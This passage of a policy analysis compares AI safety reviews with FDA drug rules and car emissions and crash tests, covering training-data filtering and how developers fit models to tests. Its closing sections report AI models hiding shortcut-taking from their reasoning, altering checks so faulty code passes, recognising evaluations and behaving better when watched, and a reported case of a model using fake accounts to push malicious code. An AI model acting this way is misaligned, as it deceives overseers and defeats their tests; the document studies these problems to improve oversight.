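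These filters have to find a small number of dangerous documents in an enormous collection. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, O'Brien and colleagues first used a list of technical terms to flag documents that might be dangerous. In one version of the filter, a classifier then decided which flagged documents to remove, so that harmless articles that used the same terms could stay.

A hypothetical example shows why the second stage is useful. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 percent of them while wrongly removing 2 percent of the rest. It removes 950 dangerous documents and about 20,000 harmless ones. Losing about 2 percent of the collection would hardly affect the model's general ability, but most of the harmless documents removed would probably come from neighbouring subjects such as medicine and microbiology. A more careful second check saves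 many of them but may let a few more dangerous ones through.

In 2025, Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons material from training data, then trained models from scratch on what was left. Accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, and the models kept their useful abilities. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the models' advantage over guessing.

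O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether their filtered models could relearn the removed material. The models resisted long retraining, which is especially valuable for open weights, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

This weakness may help explain why Moonshot's removal of hacking material had a limited effect. In Moonshot's test, the model received the source code and a hint, so it did not have to remember much about each flaw. Exploiting software also draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. The overlap between hacking and ordinary programming makes hacking material harder to filter out than specialised biology facts that most users never need.

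Moonshot also started late. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which had finished pre-training by July, so any hacking knowledge from that stage was already in the weights. Anthropic filtered its data before pre-training began, as did O'Brien and colleagues.

### What the developers said, and what governments had asked

Each developer gave a reason unrelated to passing a government test. Anthropic wanted to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data instead of relying only on later training to suppress it. OpenAI was concerned that people could download gpt-oss and fine-tune it for harmful purposes. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it was still less capable in those areas than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss would not substantially advance what open models could do in biology.

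Before publishing model weights in 2025, OpenAI asked whether the release would advance the frontier, which is much the same question Moonshot asked in 2026. Moonshot's principle was therefore not new, so the company could more plausibly have adopted it without a Chinese rule.

The dates also suggest that formal testing agreements were not necessary. GPT-4o came out three months before OpenAI signed its first agreement with the American testing body. But OpenAI and other leading developers had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test models for biological and hacking risks before release. An executive order that October also required developers to report safety-test results for the largest models.

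President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and OpenAI still used its filters for gpt-oss seven months later. This is some evidence that the reporting duty wasn't the reason OpenAI kept the filters. It is weak evidence about why OpenAI built them, because reusing a filter takes far less work than developing one.

Governments can also influence training through research. *Deep Ignorance* had several co-authors who worked at UK AISI, so the British government helped show developers that filtering could work and required little computing. A developer that adopts the method would be responding to government research, even if it expected no government review of its model.

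### What a binding review could add

Developers evidently remove dangerous material even without a binding review, but they choose which subjects to filter, how much to remove and whether to measure the result. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open model was already better at hacking than the version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot released. Anyone looking for a free hacking tool can use the least restricted model, so one company's restraint does limited good unless others match it.

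A reviewer could also measure the effect better by asking for the twin as well as the released model and testing both on tasks the developer had never seen. With 400 tasks, the difference between 81.0 and 90.5 percent would have a margin of error of about 5 points, small enough to distinguish the difference from chance. The reviewer could then train the released model on hacking material and record how quickly the lost ability returned. This second result may matter more for models with open weights, because a determined attacker could retrain them in the same way.

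A requirement to filter pre-training data would have to reach the developer before that stage began, along with an agreed way of checking it.

A fixed limit on hacking ability might bring the largest gain. Moonshot's principle allows open models to become more dangerous as long as closed models do so first, so it will permit more capable open models as closed ones improve. K3 solved a third of the company's hacking tasks in July, and K3.1 Pro solved four-fifths of them in October, after Moonshot removed the material from training. A regulator could instead bar developers from publishing any model above a set level of hacking ability, although it would have to choose the level and persuade other countries to enforce it too.

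## How drug regulation changed clinical trials

Drug regulators already set the kind of fixed limit that a reviewer of open models would need. In December 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told makers of diabetes drugs how much extra heart risk they had to rule out, and companies redesigned their trials to do it. Clinical trials leave public records, so researchers can measure changes to them far better than changes to AI training.

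### What companies know before a trial begins

A company usually tests a new drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 trials are small and mainly meant to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials give an early indication of whether the drug works. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients, and supply most of the evidence for the regulator's decision.

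A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures. Some endpoints, such as survival, matter to patients directly. A surrogate endpoint stands in for one of these, as tumour shrinkage does for longer life. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, but a drug can improve a surrogate without helping patients. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its main results in 1991, drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats in heart-attack survivors but raised their death rate.

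Long before they apply for approval, American companies can find out which endpoints the FDA will accept. The agency publishes guidance for many diseases and holds end-of-phase-2 meetings, where a company presents its phase 3 plan and officials say whether they consider the endpoints, patients and trial size adequate. The company can still change the plan cheaply at that point.

A company that wants more certainty can request a special protocol assessment. If the FDA agrees in writing that a trial's design could support approval, it can later withdraw that agreement only for limited reasons, such as an important scientific problem that emerged after the trial began. Amarin had such an agreement for a trial that showed its fish-oil drug lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The FDA withdrew the agreement in 2013 because other trials had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides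 prevented heart attacks.

### Ruling out heart risk in diabetes drugs

Regulators had long approved diabetes drugs based on whether they lowered blood sugar, a surrogate for avoiding the disease's complications. Then evidence emerged that some treatments might lower blood sugar and still harm the heart. According to an FDA (2018) background document, a 2007 analysis of 42 trials suggested that the drug rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by 43 percent. In a large 2008 trial, 257 patients died under intensive blood-sugar control, compared with 203 under standard treatment.

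The FDA responded with *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), guidance that applied immediately. Companies were to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on the new drug with the rate in a comparison group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of these rates had to be below 1.8, which would mean that such events were 80 percent more frequent on the drug. If the upper end fell between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could sell the drug but would generally have to run another trial to show that it was below 1.3.

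These two numbers determine roughly how many events a company has to observe. With two equal groups and D events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 2/√D. The upper end of the interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. A company that wants a 90 percent chance of passing with a harmless drug needs another 1.28 standard errors of room for bad luck. All of this has to fit between ln 1, which is zero, and the logarithm of the ratio it must rule out (HR):

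D = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln HR)²

For a ratio of 1.8, this gives 41.99/0.3455, or 122 events after rounding up. For 1.3 it gives 41.99/0.0688, or 611. Ruling out the smaller risk therefore takes five times as many events.

Diabetes trials had typically lasted three to six months and enrolled fairly healthy people, so they could hardly produce even 122 events. If 1 percent of such patients had an event each year, a six-month trial would need about 24,400 patients to reach that number. A two-year trial in patients with a yearly risk of 4 percent would need only about 1,500. The FDA recommended enrolling older and sicker patients and suggested that trials last at least two years.

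Companies changed their trials accordingly. The FDA's background document covers three drugs whose makers completed their original trials under the old approach and later ran large heart-outcome trials. The last column of the table adds a calculation of what the upper limit would be if groups of equal size had the same event rate.

| Drug and evidence | Cardiovascular events | Upper limit of the ratio |
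|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin, original application | 40 | 1.86 |
| Saxagliptin, later trial | 1,222 | 1.12 |
| Liraglutide, original application | 38 | 1.89 |
| Liraglutide, later trial | 1,302 | 1.11 |
| Alogliptin, original application | 18 | 2.52 |
| Alogliptin, later trial | 621 | 1.17 |

The number of cardiovascular events rose more than thirtyfold for each drug. With the original numbers, the trials would not have ruled out a risk ratio of 1.8 even for a drug that had no effect on risk. The patients also changed. In saxagliptin's phase 3 trials, between 3 and 13 percent of patients had a history of coronary artery disease, while nearly 80 percent of the 16,492 people in the later trial had established cardiovascular disease.

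Companies might have run larger trials anyway, because the rosiglitazone scare had alarmed doctors and prompted lawsuits. But some of the trials show specific evidence of the FDA's influence. Before seeking approval for semaglutide, its maker ran a trial called SUSTAIN-6 in 3,297 patients and planned to continue until at least 122 of them had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death. That number is hard to explain without the 1.8 limit, because a company worried only about its reputation would have had no reason to choose it.

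### What the larger trials discovered

The trials helped companies meet the FDA's limits, and they also produced evidence of new benefits. EMPA-REG OUTCOME tested the diabetes drug empagliflozin in about 7,000 patients with cardiovascular disease. Over roughly three years, 3.7 percent of those on the drug died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9 percent on placebo. RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes* reports that results like these led the FDA to approve empagliflozin for reducing cardiovascular deaths as well as blood sugar.

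The FDA had asked companies only to rule out harm, so this benefit was largely a by-product. But the drug did not clearly reduce non-fatal heart attacks, and strokes may have become slightly more common. *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* lists five more trials with unexpected benefits. Other trials revealed problems that small trials would probably have missed, such as more hospital admissions for heart failure with saxagliptin and more amputations with canagliflozin.

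None of the trials found that the drugs raised the risk of heart attacks and similar events, the concern that had prompted the trials. The FDA may have made companies spend heavily to rule out a risk these drugs didn't have. But companies may also have abandoned some drugs before large trials because early signs of this risk led them to expect failure.

By October 2018 eight drugs had completed such trials, and the FDA asked its advisers whether to continue requiring them. They voted to keep the trials but improve them. The agency went further than the vote suggested and withdrew the 2008 guidance and its two limits in a draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). It proposed instead that companies collect at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a new drug in phase 3 and include at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, 600 over 65 and 500 with chronic kidney disease.

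The draft calls for much less certainty about heart risk. If 2 percent of patients had an event each year, 4,000 patient-years would produce 80 events on the drug, and perhaps 160 counting a comparison group of equal size. That is enough to rule out a risk ratio of 1.8 but far too few to rule out 1.3. The draft still preserves one lesson of the earlier trials, that companies can learn something useful by including older and sicker patients.

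The change also allows a second test of whether the 2008 limits made heart-outcome trials large. If companies ran smaller trials after 2020 for drugs with no sign of heart risk, that would be evidence that the limits did. If the trials stayed large, companies may have wanted the marketing advantage of a proven heart benefit.

### Which cancer drugs companies choose to develop

A regulator's requirements can also affect which projects a company takes on. To win approval for a cancer drug, a company usually has to show that patients live longer. That takes little time if most patients die within months, but many years if most survive.

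Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) describe two prostate cancer trials in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* One tested a drug for cancer that had spread, followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years. The other tested a treatment for early cancer, followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. A private company paid for the short trial and the National Cancer Institute paid for the long one. A company that filed a 20-year patent at the start of an 18-year trial would have only two years of protection left when the trial ended, not counting any extension.

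The economists matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Combinations with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to other organs, about 10 percent of whom survived five years. Just over 6,000 were open to patients whose cancer had not spread, about 70 percent of whom survived that long. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

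Early cancers might be less profitable or harder to treat, so Budish and colleagues examined leukaemias and lymphomas. The FDA has long accepted blood-cell counts and related measures as surrogate endpoints for these blood cancers, so companies do not have to wait to see how long patients live. Surrogates supported 92 percent of blood-cancer approvals in their data, compared with 53 percent for other cancers.

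Among blood cancers the pattern disappeared, and if anything there were more trials where patients lived longer. Blood cancers with very low survival had about as many trials as other cancers with similarly low survival. This is what we would expect if surrogate endpoints explain the difference, because a surrogate saves little time when patients die quickly. If blood cancers were just easier to study, they should have had more trials at every level of survival.

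Public funders also prefer a shorter wait, so the blood-cancer comparison alone can't show that companies are too impatient. Budish and colleagues therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. A 10-point increase in survival was associated with about 9 percent fewer public trials and about 13 percent fewer private ones. All six drugs the FDA had approved for preventing cancer had relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

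They then estimated how much life was lost because of the long waits. If survival for other cancers had improved as it did for blood cancers, five-year survival in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. Each patient would have lived about 1.07 years longer, which adds up to 890,000 life-years for all Americans diagnosed in 2003. They call the estimate "rough at best". Their 95 percent range is 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years, or $7 billion to $172 billion if a year of life is valued at $100,000.

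The figure does not measure harm done by the FDA. Part of the loss is unavoidable unless a trustworthy surrogate exists, because trials must otherwise run long enough to show whether patients live longer. The economists attribute the rest to the design of patents and to companies' preference for quick returns, but could not separate the two. The comparison assumes that blood cancers are like other cancers in every relevant way except their endpoints. The check on low-survival cancers supports this assumption but can't prove it, because blood cancers with good survival rates could still have been unusually promising for scientific reasons.

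Accepting more surrogate endpoints would shorten trials, but *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care* argues that surrogates such as tumour shrinkage don't reliably predict whether patients will benefit. Companies and researchers already use them widely. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers*, only a third of randomised trials in those cancers had overall survival as the main endpoint. The share was half in lung cancer and 12 percent in breast cancer, where patients tend to live much longer. This difference is consistent with researchers choosing endpoints partly to avoid a long wait.

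### Confirming a drug's benefit sooner

The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit in another trial. Some companies took many years to do this, partly because they were already selling the drug, and partly because patients who could get it from their doctor had less reason to join a trial that might give them something else.

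In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Congress also required companies to report on the trial's progress every six months and gave the agency a faster way to withdraw approval if the trial does not confirm the drug's benefit.

A company that expects this requirement has to plan and pay for the second trial before it knows whether it can sell the drug. It may prefer to run one large randomised trial, use early tumour results to seek accelerated approval, and keep following the same patients to see whether they live longer. That would change how trials are designed, because many companies had sought accelerated approval with small trials that had no comparison group.

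The law's effect is hard to isolate because the FDA was already pressing cancer drug companies to start confirmatory trials earlier. The simplest measure would be the share of accelerated approvals for which a confirmatory trial was enrolling patients on the day of approval. If that share had been rising steadily before December 2022, only an increase beyond the earlier trend would be evidence that the law had an effect. That increase would show that trials started sooner, but it would not show whether companies had designed them better.

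### Finding a better dose

Expected review can also change the product that patients take, by changing its dose. Cancer researchers traditionally looked for the highest dose patients could tolerate, because a higher dose of older chemotherapy generally killed more of the tumour. But *Information borrowing in phase II randomized dose-ranging clinical trials in oncology* explains that the highest tolerable dose of a newer targeted drug is not necessarily the most effective.

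The traditional method also uses very few patients. Researchers give a dose to three people and raise it if none has a severe reaction. If one does, they treat three more and raise the dose only if none of those reacts. If a dose causes severe reactions in 30 percent of patients, the chance that researchers will go on to a higher one is about 49 percent (0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343).

In 2021 the FDA began Project Optimus to change this practice. The agency wants companies to discuss dosing with it well before the trials meant to support approval, and to compare several doses in randomised trials as early as possible (FDA, *Project Optimus*). *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) describes the guidance that followed in 2024, which covers milder but persistent side effects and patients' own reports as well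 as severe reactions.

Suppose a drug shrinks tumours in 41 percent of patients at 200 milligrams and in 40 percent at 100, but side effects force 30 percent of patients to stop treatment at the higher dose and 12 percent at the lower. A company that looked only for the highest tolerable dose would probably choose 200 milligrams, but comparing the two doses would give it a strong reason to choose 100.

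Companies seem to be planning more of these comparisons, but published accounts disagree about how many. Deepak Bhamidipati of the Sarah Cannon Research Institute, an American cancer research organisation, studied early-phase trial protocols with colleagues. In Targeted Oncology's *FDA's Project Optimus Drives Increased Dose Optimization in Early Trials* (2025), he describes an increase from less than 20 percent of protocols in 2021 to the vast majority in 2024. But his co-author Vivek Subbiah wrote, in a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials*, that 30 percent of 367 trials from 2021 to 2024 included plans to optimise the dose.

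Both figures could be right if nearly all the growth came at the end. If each year had the same number of trials, shares of 15 percent in each of the first three years and 80 percent in the fourth would average 31 percent. But Subbiah wrote that 30 percent "now" include such plans, which seems to mean the current share rather than a four-year average. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

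*Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* attributes the increase to the final guidance of August 2024. That can't be the whole explanation, because the guidance came out only four months before the end of the study period. If the FDA caused most of the change, companies must have been responding to its earlier announcements and advice, which would make this a good example of companies acting before guidance is final.

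Some of the change might have happened without the FDA. Subbiah also reported that the share of trials using Bayesian designs, which update the choice of dose as results come in, rose from 48 to 75 percent. Statisticians had been developing such methods since the 1990s, and Riviere and colleagues found more than 40 papers a year on dose-finding designs from 2017 onwards, well before Project Optimus. A better measure of success than the plans in trial protocols would be how often companies chose a lower dose after comparing several, and whether patients did as well on it.

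### Registration and the fall in positive results

A disclosure rule also changed medical research. Since about 2000, researchers running large American trials have had to register them publicly on ClinicalTrials.gov and declare the main endpoint in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs and supplements, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency.

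Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main endpoint, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

The likely explanation is that researchers could previously measure many outcomes and emphasise whichever looked best. If a useless treatment has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome, it has about a 22 percent chance of doing so on at least one of ten independent outcomes. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. If the researchers had been free to call that measure their main endpoint, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, much like the earlier ones.

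Kaplan and Irvin caution that they can't establish cause. In their data, all of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. They checked whether the later trials used tougher comparisons and found that about the same share used placebos in both periods.

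Their list of trials also suggests that registration mostly affected reporting. Of the 25 later trials, 18 received their first funding before 2000, so researchers had planned them before the registry opened to the public. Registration could still have stopped those researchers from changing the main endpoint after seeing the results, but it came too late to shape most of the trials' designs.

This evidence concerns trial registration, not drug approval. The trials were publicly funded and tested treatments the FDA had already approved, so the evidence can't show how companies behave when they expect a regulator to judge a new drug. It does suggest that companies will report far more successes to a reviewer if they can choose their measure of success after seeing the results than if they must choose it beforehand.

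### How a drug differs from a model

A drug company has largely settled on its molecule before the main trials. If it changed the molecule after phase 3, it would have a new drug and have to repeat most of the testing. Expecting a review therefore mainly affects what evidence a company collects, which dose it chooses and which projects it takes on. For example, the 2008 guidance added to what doctors knew about empagliflozin without changing the molecule.

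An AI developer can retrain a model days before release. Safety tuning is quick enough that Chinese companies can repeat it between rounds of official testing. An expected review can therefore change the product, which rarely happens so late with a drug. But a developer could also test one version and release another, so the test results may not apply to the released model. For this reason, makers of medical AI have had to freeze their models or agree on changes with regulators in advance.

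| | Drug | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the main tests | The molecule | Most pre-training, but not the tuning |
| What an expected review can change | Evidence, dose, choice of patients and projects | Data, training objectives, tuning, filters and evidence |
| Time needed for a late change | Years for a new molecule | Days or weeks for tuning, months for pre-training |
| If the product changes after testing | The company usually needs new evidence | Depends on the regime |
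| Public record made before the results | Trial registry | Rarely any |

Pre-training is more like choosing a molecule than tuning is, because a developer can't change pre-training without starting again. Drug companies do sometimes alter their molecules because they expect a review, if they consider it early enough. In the late 1990s several medicines, including the hay-fever drug terfenadine, left the market because they could trigger a fatal heart rhythm. Many such drugs block a heart-cell channel called hERG. Regulators and companies agreed on international testing guidelines in 2005, and chemists now routinely screen early candidates for this effect and redesign or drop the worst ones.

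This screening is the closest parallel in medicine to filtering training data before pre-training. It worked because the test was cheap and chemists could use it years before applying for approval. Companies also wanted to avoid the lost sales and lawsuits that follow when a drug is withdrawn. But a strict screen can eliminate useful molecules. Verapamil, a long-established heart drug, blocks the same channel but rarely causes the dangerous rhythm.

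Drug rules also give companies clearer and stronger incentives than most AI reviews do. The FDA published the 1.8 and 1.3 limits, so a statistician could calculate how large a trial a company needed. Among AI reviews, China's are the most similar because their pass marks are published, while the National Security Agency's hacking threshold is secret.

The FDA's guidance was not legally binding, and a company could propose another approach. But a company can't sell a new drug in the United States without the agency's approval, so ignoring its stated preferences would have been very risky. A 2007 law also allowed the FDA to require the later trials to rule out a ratio of 1.3. In the simple model of a developer's choice, a drug company that fails loses the entire American market for the drug, and few AI developers face a comparable loss.

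The limits stayed in place for more than 11 years, long enough for companies to design, run and report trials that took several years each. AI rules have changed much faster. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems before they took effect, and American testing arrangements changed several times in 2026. A developer has less reason to plan an expensive training run around a requirement that may disappear before the run ends.

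For all these reasons, the size of the effects in medicine is a poor guide to AI. The thirtyfold increase in heart events shows that companies will make very expensive changes when a regulator sets a clear limit, controls access to the market and gives them time. It doesn't imply that a model review would increase safety tuning by anything like as much.

The same conditions make the effects easier to measure. Economists could count cancer trials over 38 years because a public registry listed them. Anyone can also compare the 122 events planned for SUSTAIN-6 with the number that the FDA's limit implies. AI developers rarely publish a training plan before carrying it out. If they registered their data filters, safety-tuning goals and main tests before each large run, outsiders could see which plans changed after a government announced a new requirement.

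AI researchers have an advantage over drug researchers because a developer can train a twin model, as Moonshot did, to isolate the effect of a single change. Drug researchers can't start again with the same patients and a different drug.

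## When training only teaches a model to pass

To satisfy the FDA's limits on heart risk, a company had to show that its drug did not cause many more heart attacks, which was what the agency wanted to know. Most tests of AI models are less direct. Testers ask a model a few hundred or a few thousand questions and infer how it will behave in millions of conversations they will never see. A developer can therefore train a model to do well on the questions without making it much safer in use.

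Fitting to the test means changing a product so that it scores better on an assessment without a matching improvement in what the assessors want to measure. A developer can do this without intending to cheat. It may tune a model on last year's test questions, see the score rise and sincerely believe it has solved the problem.

### A known question bank

The problem is clearest when a developer trains a model on questions that later appear in its test, which China's standard seems to allow when a company does its own testing. Suppose the model gives safe answers to 98 percent of the questions in the bank it trained on but only 80 percent of new questions on the same subjects, and the pass mark is 90 percent. If half the test comes from the bank, the model scores 89 percent and fails. If 60 percent comes from the bank, the same model scores 90.8 percent and passes. Only the mix of questions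 has changed, and the model passes once about 56 percent of them come from the bank.

The score also hides how much good the tuning did. The table compares that model with three other invented versions.

| Version | Safe answers to bank questions (%) | Safe answers to fresh questions (%) | Score if 60% of the test comes from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 70 | 70 | 70.0 |
| Tuned, no effect beyond the bank | 98 | 70 | 86.8 |
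| Tuned, some effect beyond the bank | 98 | 80 | 90.8 |
| Tuned on a wide range of questions | 92 | 91 | 91.6 |

The model that scores 90.8 did improve, answering 10 percent more of the fresh questions safely than before tuning. But its score rose by about 21 points, so roughly half the apparent progress came from fitting to the test. Its final score is also within a point of the broadly tuned model's, although it gives more than twice as many unsafe answers to fresh questions.

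An assessor could detect this by reporting scores for the two kinds of question separately. With 200 questions of each kind, the 18-point gap would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so it would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

A developer can also fit a test without training on any of its questions, by choosing among versions of a model. Suppose a company has ten versions that would each answer 88 percent of all possible questions safely, and it tests each on a different random sample of 300. Each version has about a 16 percent chance of scoring at least 90 percent by luck, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 83 percent.

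Keeping the question bank secret helps only until developers have seen the questions. A company can usually record what testers type into its service, so every round of testing reveals some of them. If officials draw 200 questions at random from a secret bank of 1,000 each time, the company will have seen about 49 percent of the bank after three rounds and 59 percent after four. A model that is 98 percent safe on questions the company has seen and 80 percent safe on the rest would be expected to score 88.8 percent in the fourth round and 90.6 percent in the fifth, and would pass without having become any safer on new questions.

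### What car makers did

Car makers have faced official tests for much longer than AI developers, and several well-documented cases show how they responded. Volkswagen's is the most blatant. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, and ran the pollution controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this, but researchers had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

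Fitting is harder to spot when nobody has written software to detect a test. European governments measured cars' carbon emissions with a standard laboratory test, and in 2009 the EU adopted limits based on the results. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) compared the official figures with how much fuel cars used on the road, using records from a Dutch fuel-card company. Reynaert told Lubes'n'Greases, a trade magazine, that the gap was about 10 percent in 2004, which he considered normal. It averaged more than 50 percent for 2014 models, according to an earlier summary of the research.

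A car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would therefore have used about 5.5 litres on the road in 2004, and a 2014 model with the same rating would have used more than 7.5. The economists concluded that about 65 percent of the fuel savings measured in the laboratory since the policy began did not occur on the road. Drivers with company fuel cards may drive harder than others, but that would explain a large gap between rated and actual fuel use better than a growing one. The other 35 percent was real, so the policy did change cars, though by much less than the official figures suggested.

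Reynaert and Sallee also found that car buyers probably gained from the gaming overall, even when it fooled them, because makers passed on some of their savings as lower prices. The harm fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions. Similarly, if an AI developer only appears to have made its model worse at helping hackers, its customers may get a cheaper and more capable product, while the hackers' victims are harmed. Regulators therefore can't count on customers to complain about this kind of fitting.

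Carmakers were less cynical in fitting their cars to an American crash test. They made real improvements, but only to what the test measured. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, began crashing cars into a barrier that struck only the outer quarter of the front on the driver's side. Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Considers Passenger Side Crash Testing* reports that 13 manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

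The institute then tested whether passengers had benefited too. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson did as well on that side. Of the others, three would have rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor, according to Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*.

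The RAV4's result in an older test suggests why. That test involves 40 percent of the car's front, and in it the RAV4 protected its passenger as well as its driver. Mueller pointed out in *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection* that carmakers sell many models worldwide, and that countries where the driver sits on the right run the older test on that side. Toyota therefore had a reason to strengthen both sides for the older test but only one for the newer test.

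Seven SUVs are a small sample, and a car's two sides also differ for ordinary engineering reasons. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) explains that a solution for the left side might not work on the right. The institute's remedy was to add a test of the passenger's side.

An AI developer could do what the SUV makers did by tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests only in the languages and formats that testers use. The model would be safer for people who used those languages and formats. Testers would have to try others to discover that it was less safe there.

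### Training a model to keep quiet

Something similar has happened in AI training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs of cheating or deception. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Taking a shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by altering a check so that faulty code passes.

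*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the signs of shortcuts rose in proportion to the shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 it took at the start. The number it didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to about 46. A tester who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

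In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the visible reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. It was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere. There is no evidence that Google was preparing for a government test. Google presents the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

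A developer that knew regulators would read a model's reasoning might be tempted to penalise alarming passages until they became rare, and the reviewer would lose a useful warning sign. Google did this by accident, which suggests that it would be easy to do even with good intentions.

### When a model suspects a test

AI models increasingly recognise tests without anyone having set out to teach them to, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers had to program to recognise an emissions test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British institute AISI, reports that several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening. In one result, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that AISI tested before release considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of the test episodes.

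Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it, and published figures on awareness measure several different things.

| Model | What testers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% of transcripts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Correctly identified an evaluation | 80% of the time |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Disclosed that it knew | 2.3% of interactions |
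| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Considered whether it was under evaluation | 96% of episodes |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs linked the suspicion to a choice it made | 43% of audit transcripts |

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the British government tests that produced the Opus 4.6 figures. Those figures suggest that testers who rely on what a model writes will miss most of its awareness of being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives the figure for Mythos Preview.

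The 43 percent figure is the most directly relevant to fitting. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity during each audit, and an AI judge scored how strongly awareness of a test seemed to influence a concrete choice. The equivalent figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

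Experiments suggest that models usually behave better when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while inducing it reduced such behaviour.

Even a moderate effect could make test results misleading. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2 percent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 20 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of official test tasks but only 10 percent of ordinary tasks, testers will record harm in 3.8 percent of tasks, while users will encounter it in 18.2 percent. Nobody has published the figures needed for this calculation for Mythos 5.2.

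According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved less harmfully than Mythos 5 in simulations of the British government's hacking tests because they were better trained or because they recognized the test. If recognizing the test explains most of the difference, the models changed less than the scores suggest.

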